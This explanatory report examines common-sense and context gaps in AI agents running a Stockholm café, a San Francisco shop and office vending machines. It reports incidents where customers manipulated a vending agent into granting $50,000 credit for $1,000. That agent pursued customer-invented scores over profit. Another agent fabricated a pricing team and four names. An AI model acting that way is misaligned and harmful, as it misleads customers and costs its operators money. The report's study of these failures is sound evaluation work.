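# Common-sense and context gaps in AI agents: mistakes a human employee would not make, and how to find them before deployment

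## What is a common-sense or context gap?

In the spring of 2026, an AI system running a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that has no stove. When the baristas said they could not cook the eggs, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts AI systems in charge of real businesses and observes the results, set up the café and published the story. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The system, which Andon Labs calls Mona, is an **agent**, meaning a language model that uses tools such as email, a payment card or a camera and chooses its own steps towards a goal. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text. Willison defines an agent more briefly as a model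 "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

The software around the model is the **scaffold**, which includes its instructions, tools, memory and required procedures. At the café, the instructions were brief. The team told the agent to run the place profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details on its own, and ask for new tools if it needed them (Brooks, 2026, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, Associated Press). The model inside a scaffold can be replaced. By June, Andon Labs had swapped Google's Gemini for OpenAI's GPT 5.5. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the barista Kajetan Grzelczak describes a manager that used to be relaxed about everything and now checks the stock down to the box. A mistake by "the agent" can therefore come from the model, the scaffold, or the interaction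 between them.

A model can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its **context window**. It can't use text outside the window unless the scaffold puts it back in. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that once old orders drop out of the window, the agent forgets that it placed them.

The café is a **field trial**, a test in which the agent does a real job among real people, with limits on the harm it can do. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café was still running and still not making a profit. In a **simulation**, software or scripted actors stand in for the workplace and its people. Andon Labs began with a simulated test of business management called Vending-Bench. It then moved on to seven physical vending machines, described in its *Safety Report* (2025), in the offices of AI companies and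 related businesses.

### The two gaps

A **common-sense gap** is a failure to apply knowledge that almost any adult has, such as that cut flowers wilt or that a courier cannot walk through a locked door. A **context gap** is a failure that comes from not having, or not seeking, facts about a particular place, group or situation. A rough test is whether a sensible adult who had never seen the workplace, and had only the information the agent had, would have avoided the mistake without asking anyone. If so, the gap is one of common sense, but if they would have needed to look around or ask, it is one of context. The egg episode has some of each, since the missing stove is a fact about one kitchen, while how eggs behave in a very hot oven is general knowledge, though perhaps not quite every adult has it.

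Context gaps divide further by what the agent is missing. **Local knowledge** is facts about one site: its equipment, layout, stock, suppliers and routines. **Social knowledge** is understanding what people in a given role or culture expect, permit and resent. The café agent lacked local knowledge when it booked a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery with a driver who, as Nextgov/FCW's reporter learned, had neither a key nor a door code. It lacked social knowledge, or failed to use it, when it kept messaging the baristas outside working hours, which Brooks calls a workplace no-no in Sweden. The distinction is useful because an owner can supply the two kinds of knowledge in different ways. A photograph and a stock list cover much of the local knowledge about a kitchen, but few workplaces keep a list of what their staff resent.

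The words "or not seeking" in the definition matter because a common-sense gap often lies behind a context gap. The agent lacks a fact and also fails to notice that it lacks it. Most adults put in charge of an unfamiliar kitchen would ask what it contains before buying food for it, and that habit of asking is itself common sense. It still makes sense to classify the mistake by the missing fact, because somebody can supply that fact quickly, but doing so fixes only that mistake and doesn't teach the agent to ask.

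Neither gap has much to do with how hard a task is. Current models do well on written exams in law, medicine and mathematics that most adults would fail, and the café agent was also good at paperwork. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that when Andon Labs sent the agent the lease, it drew up a prioritised list of tasks that included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Most of what matters in an exam question or a lease is in the text, but much of what matters in a kitchen is not written down.

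### Other failures that look the same

Many bad decisions by agents involve neither gap, and the outcome alone does not show which kind of failure caused it. For example, the owner of a small flower shop run by an agent might come in one morning to find several hundred dead tulips by the back door. Any of the following could explain it.

| Failure | What the agent did | What would have prevented it |
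| --- | --- | --- |
| Common-sense gap | Bought a month's supply at once because the bulk price was lower | Applying a fact it could have stated if anyone had asked: cut tulips do not last a month |
| Context gap (local knowledge) | Booked the delivery for a Monday, when the shop is closed | The opening hours, or a question about them |
| Context gap (social knowledge) | Messaged the assistant on her day off to bring the flowers indoors, and counted on her doing it | Knowing that staff there do not answer messages on days off |
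| Lack of skill | Needed 40 stems, confused stems with bunches, and ordered 40 bunches of ten | A second check of the sum |
| Fabrication | Assured the owner that the wholesaler takes back unsold flowers, an arrangement the model had made up | Checking the wholesaler's terms before making the claim |
| Manipulation | Believed a stranger who posed as the owner and wanted tulips for a wedding | Verifying the sender |
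| Wrong goal | Predicted that most of the tulips would wilt and ordered them anyway, to please the wholesaler's salesman | A different aim; more facts about tulips or the shop would change nothing |

The distinctions matter because each kind of failure needs a different fix, as the right-hand column shows. If an owner mistakes a skill failure for a context gap, they will write a longer description of the shop, and the agent will get the same sum wrong next week. An owner who mistakes a wrong goal for a lack of common sense will explain wilting to an agent that can already predict it, which won't change the agent's goal.

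Real incidents usually belong in several rows of the table. The best documented example comes from Andon Labs' vending machines, where an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet declared a "Happy Hour" and began selling everything for $1. A customer asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, then put up $1,000. The agent at first recorded $1,000 of credit, which would have been harmless. Ben told it to recalculate at $50 per dollar, and it agreed that he had $50,000. Shortly afterwards, it let him pay the original $1,000 out of his new credit. Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000.

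The exchange involved manipulation, since Ben was pushing for an absurd bargain, and Andon Labs reports that people at the host companies try to fool the agents several times on most days. The agent was also pursuing the wrong goal. A customer had asked it to print a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message, and in Andon Labs' judgement it was working for those scores far more than for profit. It also showed a common-sense gap, because a shop that hands out $50 for $1 cannot stay open. During the same Happy Hour, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Andon Labs treats the incident both as misalignment (its word for an agent that pursues something other than what its operators intended) and as a lack of general reasoning. That seems right, but outsiders can't easily judge how much weight each deserves, because the company anonymised the exchanges and cut the messages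 it considered irrelevant.

Fabrication partly overlaps with these gaps. The vending agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders. Andon Labs thinks most of this was unintentional, because the correct information no longer fitted in the context window or the agent had not used the tool that would have verified its claim. Such errors look like inventions to the customer, but they come from a missing fact. Missing information about the workplace does not explain another case, in which an agent was asked who set its prices and described a pricing team that did not exist. When asked for names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had none, then supplied four.

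### "No human employee would do this"

Andon Labs writes of the one-dollar Cybertruck that "a human would never make such a mistake". Most readers will agree, but to use the phrase as a general standard, we need to specify which human, how much training they have had on the site, and what access they have to it.

People differ greatly in what they bring to a job. PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* compares the café agent's order of thousands of rubber gloves with its writer's own worst ordering mistake as a bar manager, twenty bottles of grenadine, which were at least usable in the end. The criticism is fair, but the comparison is with an experienced manager who counted the stock himself and sometimes served the drinks. About thirty people applied for the barista's job in Stockholm, some of them with doctorates, and the agent hired Grzelczak, who had four years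 of experience making coffee. Presumably all thirty knew that frying an egg requires heat, but only someone who had been in the kitchen or asked about it could have known that there was no stove.

The comparison also depends on training at the site. A new employee usually gets a tour, some corrections and a few days in which colleagues expect silly questions. The egg order came in the agent's first week of handling inventory, so the agent is better compared with a manager in their first week than with one who has worked in the same building for years.

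Access may matter most. The café agent applied to the police for permission to put seats outside and included a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision. A person managing the café from another city, only by email and chat, might also have drawn a bad sketch, but they might well have asked a barista for a photograph first.

The right comparison depends on the question. To learn what the *model* lacks, the human should work under the agent's conditions, with the same messages and notes and no chance to walk in and look. The score that people reach on the same task under these conditions is the **human baseline**, and without it a claim about what humans would never do rests on intuition. An owner deciding whether to put an agent in charge should instead compare it with the manager they would otherwise employ, who has a key, can see the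 premises and can talk to colleagues. An agent could match people working under its own conditions and still do far worse than that manager. The fault would then lie more in the working arrangement than in the model, but the owner would lose the same money.

### Three older accounts

The idea that a machine might lack common sense is almost as old as AI research. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, presented a paper called *Programs with Common Sense* at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, and it was published in 1959. In it he proposed a program called the advice taker, which he and Minsky described in an MIT progress report as a system for instructing a computer "in declarative, as well as imperative, sentences". This meant that a person could give the computer facts and leave it to work out what followed, as well as give it commands. By McCarthy's definition,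 a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what it is told.

McCarthy's criterion concerns the *use* of knowledge, which is why the definition above describes a common-sense gap as a failure to apply it. A model may correctly answer that cut flowers wilt and still order a month's worth. By McCarthy's standard, an agent that has been told "the kitchen has no stove" should conclude without further help that it shouldn't buy food that needs frying. An agent that hasn't been told about the missing stove, and has no way to find out, does not fail his test.

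The classic text on the missing facts themselves is the economist Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central planning on the ground that much of the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. Experts can collect scientific knowledge, but there is also knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine stands idle part of the day, that a surplus could keep a firm going when supplies fail, or that a steamer is about to sail half empty. Hayek reminds readers how much they had to learn in any occupation after their theoretical training. He lists "knowledge of people" alongside knowledge of local conditions, which is close to the division between social and local knowledge used here. He thought statistics could not give a planner such facts, because compiling them means ignoring small differences that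 may affect a decision. He concluded that the planner must find a way to leave those decisions to the "man on the spot".

An agent that manages a café through a chat channel resembles Hayek's central planner in having a lot of general knowledge but little knowledge of particular circumstances. The resemblance is limited, because the planner has to follow a whole economy, while the agent has one kitchen and a few baristas who will answer its questions. Hayek's argument shows that either the facts have to reach the agent or someone who has them has to make the decision, so the agent need not fail. Both have happened on occasion at the café. For example, Grzelczak pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and the agent agreed to stop having them made ahead. Hayek also insisted that economic problems arise from change, and a description of the café that was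 accurate in April does not include the fact that the oat milk ran out this morning.

The person on the spot may also be unable to pass on what they know. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) in *Tacit Knowing*. People ride bicycles without being able to explain how they keep their balance, and they recognise a friend at a glance although any description they could give would fit millions of others. Polanyi argued that skilled people cannot list the many small details they rely on, because their attention is on the whole. In intellectual work too, medical students can read the symptoms of each disease in a textbook, but they still have to learn at the bedside what those symptoms look like. Polanyi accepted that instructions help, but said they leave a gap that learners have to close by their own effort.

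If Polanyi is right, no written briefing will ever contain everything that a good café manager knows. This probably applies more to social knowledge than to local knowledge. An experienced barista, for example, may sense that a regular customer is annoyed without being able to explain how. His argument does not obviously restrict such knowledge to humans, since people acquire it by practicing on real cases, and models also learn from examples. It also doesn't explain the mistake with the eggs, because anyone in the building could have told the agent that there was no stove.

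## Which trials have put agents in ordinary jobs, and how did they go?

The Stockholm café came late in a series of field trials that began in early 2025 with a small refrigerator in an office. Andon Labs took part in all of them, at first with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and later on its own. The agents gained a good deal of authority over the series, but profits have not grown as much. The first agent could not send a real email, while the one that manages a shop in San Francisco has a payment card, a phone line and a staff.

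| Trial | Dates | Model | Business result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Vend, phase one: an office shop in San Francisco | Early 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A loss |
| Andon Labs' network: seven vending machines in offices | Up to August 2025 | Six models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit |
| Project Vend, phase two: machines in San Francisco, New York and London | Up to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks towards the end |
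| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom | By December 2025 | Claude, in the set-ups of both phases | Reporters obtained free goods; Anthropic gives no figures |
| Andon Market: a shop in San Francisco | Since April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 budget; still losing money in September |
| Andon Café: a café in Stockholm | Since April 2026 | Gemini, then GPT-5.5 | Budget of at least $21,000; still no profit in November |

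### Vending machines in offices

In the first trial, which the two companies called Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The shop was a refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. Anthropic gave it web search, an email tool, a place to keep notes on balances and expected cash flow, control of the checkout prices, and access to Slack, a workplace messaging service where customers could ask for products.

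The agent's emails went only to Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the shelves when the agent asked. They also played the wholesaler, without making this clear to the agent. Phase one was therefore a field trial with customers but a simulation with suppliers, so it could reveal little about how an agent copes with real suppliers.

The shop lost money, and its net worth fell most steeply when the agent bought many metal cubes that it later sold at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run an office vending business, but it attributed many of the mistakes to a thin scaffold and expected better tools and models to fix most of them. The customers were Anthropic's own employees, and the company says they tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it.

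By the end of August 2025, Andon Labs was running seven office machines and had counted six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales across them, or about $2,000 a machine and $28 a user. Because sales were so small, the network is a better test of how agents behave than of whether they could support a business that pays rent and wages.

The agents in this network made the business decisions, but Andon Labs' staff helped with ordering and physical tasks for a fee, issued refunds by hand, and stopped at least one email that failed their review. They also reminded agents about profit, which the company found effective in countering customers' requests for favours. None of the agents made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention", as Andon Labs puts it. Without the intervention, the results would presumably have been worse.

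Some of these machines were probably Anthropic's. Several of Andon Labs' examples use the trading name Vendings and Stuff, which the Project Vend agent chose for its business. Andon Labs also describes a site where two agents handled daily operations under a third titled CEO, and Project Vend acquired the same structure. Treating the seven machines and Project Vend as separate evidence may therefore count some of it twice.

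The second phase tested Anthropic's prediction that better models and tools would help. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the agent software to track customers, a display of what each item had cost, a web browser and a way to collect payment in advance. It also required the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and added the CEO agent and another that designed merchandise. Anthropic did not let the agent pay for anything, so that a person would see each purchase first. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to the company's offices in New York and London.

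Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. The news site Observer later wrote that the business "eventually became profitable", but Anthropic concedes, in a joke about the expansion, that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The amounts were still small. In one message, the CEO agent reported revenue of $2,649 so far against a quarterly target of $15,000.

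This is the best business result in the series, and much of the improvement probably came from the newer models and the fuller scaffold. But Anthropic also says its staff, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing the agent for discounts, which may have helped. People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of awkward situations with customers. The host offices presumably charged no rent, and Anthropic does not say whether its profit figures account for the hours people spent or the cost of running the models.

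When attempts to trick the agent slowed down at Anthropic, the company handed control of it to reporters in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, who tried out the set-ups from both phases. Anthropic valued the newsroom as a hostile environment outside its control, which makes this trial more independent than the others in offices. It says that the reporters found creative ways to get goods for free, but it gives no sales, losses or duration and refers readers to the newspaper for details. It also doesn't say how many of the free goods came from the phase-two set-up, which would show whether the improvement held up with different customers.

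### A shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public. The first was Andon Market, a gift shop on Union Street in San Francisco. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, and gave a debit card to an agent called Luna with instructions to turn a profit (*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, The Star, reprinted from the *New York Times*). Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had internet access, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Andon Labs' shop and café used a lead agent with subordinate agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, according to Fortune (2026).

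The agent chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, found contractors, and interviewed and selected the staff. *Observer* reported two full-time employees, and the *Times* reported three. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks, during which it was closed for three days because of a muddled staff schedule. Observer reports that the agent estimated monthly costs at about $14,300 and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000. The cost estimate may be too low. Two full-time employees at $22 an hour, the lowest wage in the *Times* report, would cost about $7,600 a month, which brings the total with rent to more than $15,000 before buying any stock. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says the agent also estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500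 a day to break even, roughly double the revenue it expected. If the $100,000 had to cover the whole shortfall, it would last 12 to 16 months, or less if some of it had been spent on fitting out the shop.

Less than two weeks after the opening, the agent predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). The founders were right. In mid-August, The Next Web reported that the shop had made sales but no profit, and that Andon Labs had never expected a profit. t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026), a German report from September, said the shop was still losing money but its employees were content.

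Some of the lost sales may be due to the design of the experiment, which an owner who needed the income probably wouldn't choose. The founders told the *Times* that they had left off price tags so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and speak to the agent. The Next Web reports that two visitors from Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy something in June while the agent was offline, but the employee on duty had no authority to accept any form of payment. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the store lead Felix Johnson says, "We're not pushing sales."

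Andon Café opened in Stockholm in mid-April. Its agent arranged the electricity and internet contracts, secured the permits, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two baristas. An Andon Labs employee who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical side, though she rarely comes in. Backlund told Observer that the café sold 10,000 kronor (about $1,068) of goods in its first week. By May 11, sales had passed $5,700, and the café had less than $5,000 left from a budget of just over $21,000. Brooks adds that much of the spending went on one-off set-up costs.

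When Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited in June, the screen on the café's wall showed a different starting sum, 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) on March 15, and a remaining balance of 18,486 kronor (less than $2,000). Extra funding between the two reports would explain the different starting sums, although neither reporter mentions any. Without it, the café lost at most about $3,000 in roughly a month, which would suggest that the heaviest spending was over. If Andon Labs added the missing $7,000, the café could have lost around $10,000 in that time.

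Tuutti reports that by November sales had fallen to fewer than ten on most days. Ten customers would each have to spend more than 140 kronor (about $15) to match the first week's daily average. On many days the fees for running the model equal or exceed the takings. AI companies charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so the agent costs money even when nobody comes in. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* adds that the agent stopped buying fresh food in the summer and that people looking for lunch now walk out. This Vietnamese article seems to be a second-hand account of the same visit, so it needs some caution, but it fits with the sparse menu that Nextgov/FCW's reporter found in June.

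Andon Labs switched the café from Gemini to GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran it, and it has not made a profit under either. The season, the budget and the public's curiosity also changed, so the figures do not show which model is the better manager.

### A commercial rollout at Starbucks

In September 2025, Starbucks announced that it would deploy an app from the firm NomadGo, as a working tool rather than an experiment, to count ingredients such as milk and syrups and track shortages. Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, reports that the company abandoned the app after nine months. The app was probably not an agent in the sense used here, despite the headline, because its job was to count and nothing in the article suggests that it chose its own steps towards a goal. The episode is still relevant because later decisions depended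 on the app for a piece of local knowledge, what was on the shelf.

Reuters reported in February 2026, citing sources at Starbucks, that the app often miscounted or mislabelled items and missed bottles. Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington state with nine years at the company, told Fortune that stores had to spend a lot of time rearranging their storage areas to suit the app. When it overcounted an item, he said, the next shipment would be too small. In his experience, the app "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time".

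Addison is one supervisor, and other employees were more positive. Starbucks sent Fortune a handful of comments from baristas who said the tool had improved the inventory process, though one comment thanked the company for discontinuing it, saying a good idea was proving difficult to carry out. Starbucks said it discontinued the tool because it had decided to move to a single way of counting stock. Rogelberg's article gives no error rate, and NomadGo did not respond to her request for comment, so it isn't possible to say how inaccurate the app was or whether it did worse than tired baristas counting stock at closing time.

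Still, Starbucks, unlike Andon Labs, had an older system for doing the same job in the same stores, and it went back to that system. Santiago Gallino, a Wharton professor who studies retail operations, praised the decision and told Fortune that many retailers feel pressure to run AI projects before these can give concrete returns. Neither of Andon Labs' businesses, the shop on Union Street and the café in Stockholm, had a human manager before the agent took over, so there are no earlier accounts to compare the agent's results with.

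### What the record cannot show

Apart from Starbucks, this evidence comes from one operator and a small number of sites. Most of the vending machines were in technology companies' offices, and there has been only one shop and one café. These businesses differ in trade, city, model and budget, so if the café has done worse than the office machines, the cause could be the agent, the local competition or the cost of running a café.

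The agents changed even within a single site. Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases of Project Vend aren't cleanly separated, because its team kept changing the scaffold throughout. Andon Labs replaced the café's model within about two months of opening, and Petersson told KTVU that the shop would always try to use the best model available. That is reasonable for a business, and it may eventually show what an agent can achieve if its owner keeps upgrading it, but it won't show how any one model performs over a year. If a new model and a new tool arrive in the same few months, nobody can separate their effects.

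Nobody has published a count of how often people help the agents. Andon Labs describes its shop and café as having no human decision-makers, according to Fortune, but its employees do a good deal in the background. They help the shop's agent with complicated matters such as permits (Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet*), and they sort out a worker's pay when the agent cancels a shift, as bzh.life reports. Before the shop dismissed an employee in August, Andon Labs asked the agent to look up its own attendance rules and consider whether the person was still a good fit. People then reviewed the agent's recommendation and carried it out. The Next Web claims that every decision of consequence so far has followed a human prompt. That seems too strong, since the agent apparently chose the stock and the staff itself, but only a log of interventions could settle the question. The same log is needed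 to tell whether the agent saves its owner a manager's work or passes that work on to Andon Labs' engineers.

The trials also bring the organisers publicity. Barmann (2026), a local reporter, writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing for Andon Labs, and admits that his own coverage helps. This is more reason to doubt that the published incidents are typical than to doubt the figures, since months of losses would be an odd thing to invent. Amusing mistakes attract reporters, but the founders also want credit for what the agents do well. Backlund complained to Observer that a focus on failures hides how capable they are. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because it sells the models it tested. Journalists who visited the shop and the café could see what was on the shelves, but most of the financial figures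 they printed came from Andon Labs, its wall screen or the agent.

Publicity also affects sales. *On Running a Real Business*, a post that the shop published in the agent's voice 13 days after it began, says that some customers come out of curiosity about the AI and that novelty will probably bring them in only once. Axios met visitors who had made a special trip to see the experiment. The shop's early sales were therefore probably higher than they would have been without the attention. Fading curiosity could explain the café's decline since the spring, but so could an empty food counter.

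The office customers probably made the agents look worse than ordinary customers would have, because people who try to trick a shopkeeper every day cost it extra money. Andon Labs accepts that this may make its trials less realistic, but thinks finding weaknesses is worth it, at least for now. The vending trials have therefore produced plenty of evidence about how badly an agent might fail when people are determined to trick it, but little about how often it would fail in a normal week, which an owner would need ordinary customers to find out.

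Finally, profit is a crude measure of common sense. People signed the lease on Union Street, and the rent would have taken most of the shop's expected revenue whoever ran it. Many human owners also lose money in their first months. Agents can also show poor judgement while their finances improve. In the phase of Project Vend when the loss-making weeks largely disappeared, the agents were ready to go ahead with an onion contract that US law forbids, until a member of staff told them about the ban.

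## What do agents get wrong about the place and its stock?

An agent's individual mistakes are better evidence of its judgement than its profits are. Mistakes about a site and its stock fall into five groups, based on the kind of fact the agent missed.

| Kind of fact | Example | What the agent needed to know | Who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | 120 eggs for the café | The kitchen has no stove | The baristas |
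| What an object is for | Toilet-seat covers listed for sale in the shop | They were supplies for the bathroom | Unknown |
| Quantity and use | 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | What goes into the sandwiches, and how many the café sells | The baristas |
| Timing | Bread orders sent too late | The bakeries' daily deadlines | The baristas, who had no bread |
| Surroundings | Coke Zero at $3 in Anthropic's office | The fridge beside it offered the same drink free | A customer |

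The agents' access to these facts varied. The café agent had never seen the kitchen, but the shop agent had bought the toilet-seat covers itself, and a customer told the agent in Anthropic's office about the free drinks. A fuller description of the site would therefore have prevented only some of these mistakes.

Most of the café's incidents date from its first weeks. The main source is Andon Labs' May 4 post, which Willison quotes and PYMNTS summarises. But a barista and visiting reporters have since confirmed several of the details.

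### Equipment

At least three things may have gone wrong with the eggs, and each would need a different remedy.

The agent did not know that the kitchen has no stove. Neither Willison nor PYMNTS reports whether anyone had told it what the kitchen contained. It later proposed the high-speed oven, which it may have known about from an equipment list or from the baristas' complaint. Equipment lists rarely mention what a kitchen lacks, so an agent that reads "high-speed oven, fridge, coffee machine" has to infer that there is no stove, which requires knowing that the list is complete.

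The agent also failed to ask. It managed the baristas over Slack around the clock, so it could have asked them in one message. But it first had to notice that it had not checked whether the kitchen could cook eggs or whether any dish on the menu needed them. It made the mistake worse by buying ten dozen. A manager who is unsure about a new ingredient can start with a dozen eggs, which cost little if they turn out to be useless.

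By then the baristas had told the agent the fact about the site that it lacked, so its next suggestion, to cook the eggs in the high-speed oven, raises a question of general knowledge. High-speed ovens usually combine very hot air with microwaves, and a whole egg in a microwave can burst as steam builds up inside it. Most current models would probably give that warning if asked directly, so the agent may have failed to apply something it knew. This is the least certain of the three failures. Many of these ovens can cook beaten eggs in a dish, so the suggestion was reasonable if the agent meant an omelette, and the published accounts don't specify whether it meant whole eggs.

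The owner could require the agent to name the equipment each new ingredient needs and to confirm with someone on site that the equipment is there. That rule would not have stopped the suggestion about the oven, which went no further because the baristas knew better. To learn which failure matters most, the owner can rerun the decision with the missing fact supplied. If the agent still orders eggs for frying after reading that there is no stove, a better description of the kitchen will not help.

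The agent may have planned its menu with the kitchen in mind. *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, a Swedish report on the café in Dagens PS, reports that Andon Labs credits the agent with designing the menu. The menu Nextgov/FCW's reporter saw in June offered avocado toast, ham and cheese sandwiches, and cinnamon and cardamom buns, none of which needs a stove. The agent may have revised it after the trouble with the eggs. If it didn't, the original menu also suited the kitchen, and the eggs were not part of it.

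The barista Grzelczak asked for a proper sandwich fridge, but the agent looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate instead. The reporter doesn't blame the plate for the sandwiches that went bad, and slow sales may have been the main cause. But the right choice depended on how long sandwiches usually sat before they sold, which Grzelczak could see and the agent couldn't learn from comparing prices.

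### What an object is for

The shop's agent in San Francisco bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, then mistook them for merchandise and listed them for sale. *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (Barmann, 2026) relays the story from the *New York Times*. The agent got the covers' purpose wrong even though it had decided that purpose itself. The quantity may not have been absurd, since disposable covers come in packs of a hundred or more.

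Barmann doesn't explain how this happened, but an ordinary purchase record would be enough to cause it. Such records show the item, quantity and price, but often not the reason for buying. If that reason was no longer in the agent's context window, the toilet-seat covers would have looked like any other delivery to a shop. A column in the stock list separating goods for sale from supplies would probably have prevented the error. General knowledge should have prevented it too, because few people would expect a shop to sell the covers alongside mini chess sets and jars of honey.

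The agent at the same shop mistook a fixture for a movable object. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the agent repeatedly spots a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor, takes it for a loose coaster and asks an employee to remove it.

This agent can ask staff for photographs of the shop, as bzh.life reports, and it was looking at one when it made the mistake. Photographs therefore don't fully make up for missing local knowledge. From above, a plate set into the floor may look much like a coaster lying on it, but someone standing there can check by touching it with a foot. The first request was an understandable error, but the repeated requests are more worrying because they suggest that whatever the employee did or replied never reached the agent's notes. The mistake did no harm because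 the employee could tell what the object was, but a new employee following the instruction might have tried to prise a cover off electrical wiring.

The agent made a smaller mistake about the stock. Slashdot also quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who took an Olipop, a brand of soda, from the shop's fridge and tried to buy it from the agent by telephone. The agent replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. It had probably misheard, and it accepted the correction at once. But a shop assistant who misheard the word could have worked it out from the can in the customer's hand, or from knowing that the shop sells Olipop and no lollipops. The agent presumably had a record of the stock, which might have been enough to catch the mistake.

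### Quantity and use

The café's fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so the agent ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones, which keep for years, for the fresh sandwiches. Tinned tomatoes are too soft and wet for that, and Brooks reports that no dish at the café uses them. This is mainly a common-sense gap, because almost anyone who has opened a tin of tomatoes could have predicted the problem without visiting the café. The local fact the agent needed was how many sandwiches the café sold each day, which would have let it buy fresh tomatoes in smaller amounts.

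The baristas put the agent's stranger purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the Hall of Shame. In Dagens PS, Grzelczak mentions 15 kg of tinned tomatoes, nine litres of coconut milk and ten litres of oil. Andon Labs reports a larger amount of tomatoes. Grzelczak may have counted only those on the shelf, but the café had no use for tinned tomatoes in any case. The oil may have the same explanation as the eggs, since a kitchen that cannot fry anything needs very little of it.

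A café does use the other items on the shelf, in quantities that depend on how busy it is. PYMNTS reports that the café took 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks. If each customer spent about 60 kronor and used two napkins, the order of 6,000 napkins would have lasted about two months at that rate. A café with somewhere to store them might buy that many to get a lower price. By November, Tuutti was reporting fewer than ten purchases on most days, and at that rate the same napkins would last at least ten months. The order looks much worse in hindsight than it did in April, but Brooks describes the café as tiny, so storage was a problem from the start.

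The 3,000 gloves (1,500 pairs for two baristas) and the four first-aid kits are harder to defend. None of these goods spoils quickly, but they used up cash and shelf space, and the agent had little of either.

An agent can also end up with too much stock by placing many small orders. The café agent placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 on delivery fees. This fits Andon Labs' explanation that the agent forgets old orders, although two days is a short time to forget nine orders. A limit on the size of each order would have stopped a single purchase of 6,000 napkins but not ten small ones. To prevent those, the agent would need to check a list of goods already on their way.

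The candle orders at Andon Market in San Francisco are weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. Barmann, citing the *Times*, writes that the agent "cannot stop ordering candles", while bzh.life, summarising Bloomberg, reports that it ordered too many kinds of scented candle. Repeated orders would suggest that the agent lost track of what it had bought, whereas too many varieties would suggest poor judgement about what customers want. KTVU also mentions large unnecessary orders at the shop but doesn't say what they were for. None of the three gives a number of candles or compares it with sales. The shop's website lists candles alongside art prints, books and games, so they were a deliberate part of the range, and many gift shops run by people also stock too many candles.

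### Timing

Ordering bread leaves much less room for error than ordering napkins. Brooks reports that the café agent orders far too much bread on some days and misses the bakeries' daily deadlines on others, so the baristas have to take sandwiches off the menu. According to PYMNTS, it missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and then placed expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. The agent had opened the supplier accounts, so it had probably received the deadlines in writing. But a language model does nothing until the scaffold runs it, so the agent can know a deadline and still miss it. A daily reminder would be a simple precaution.

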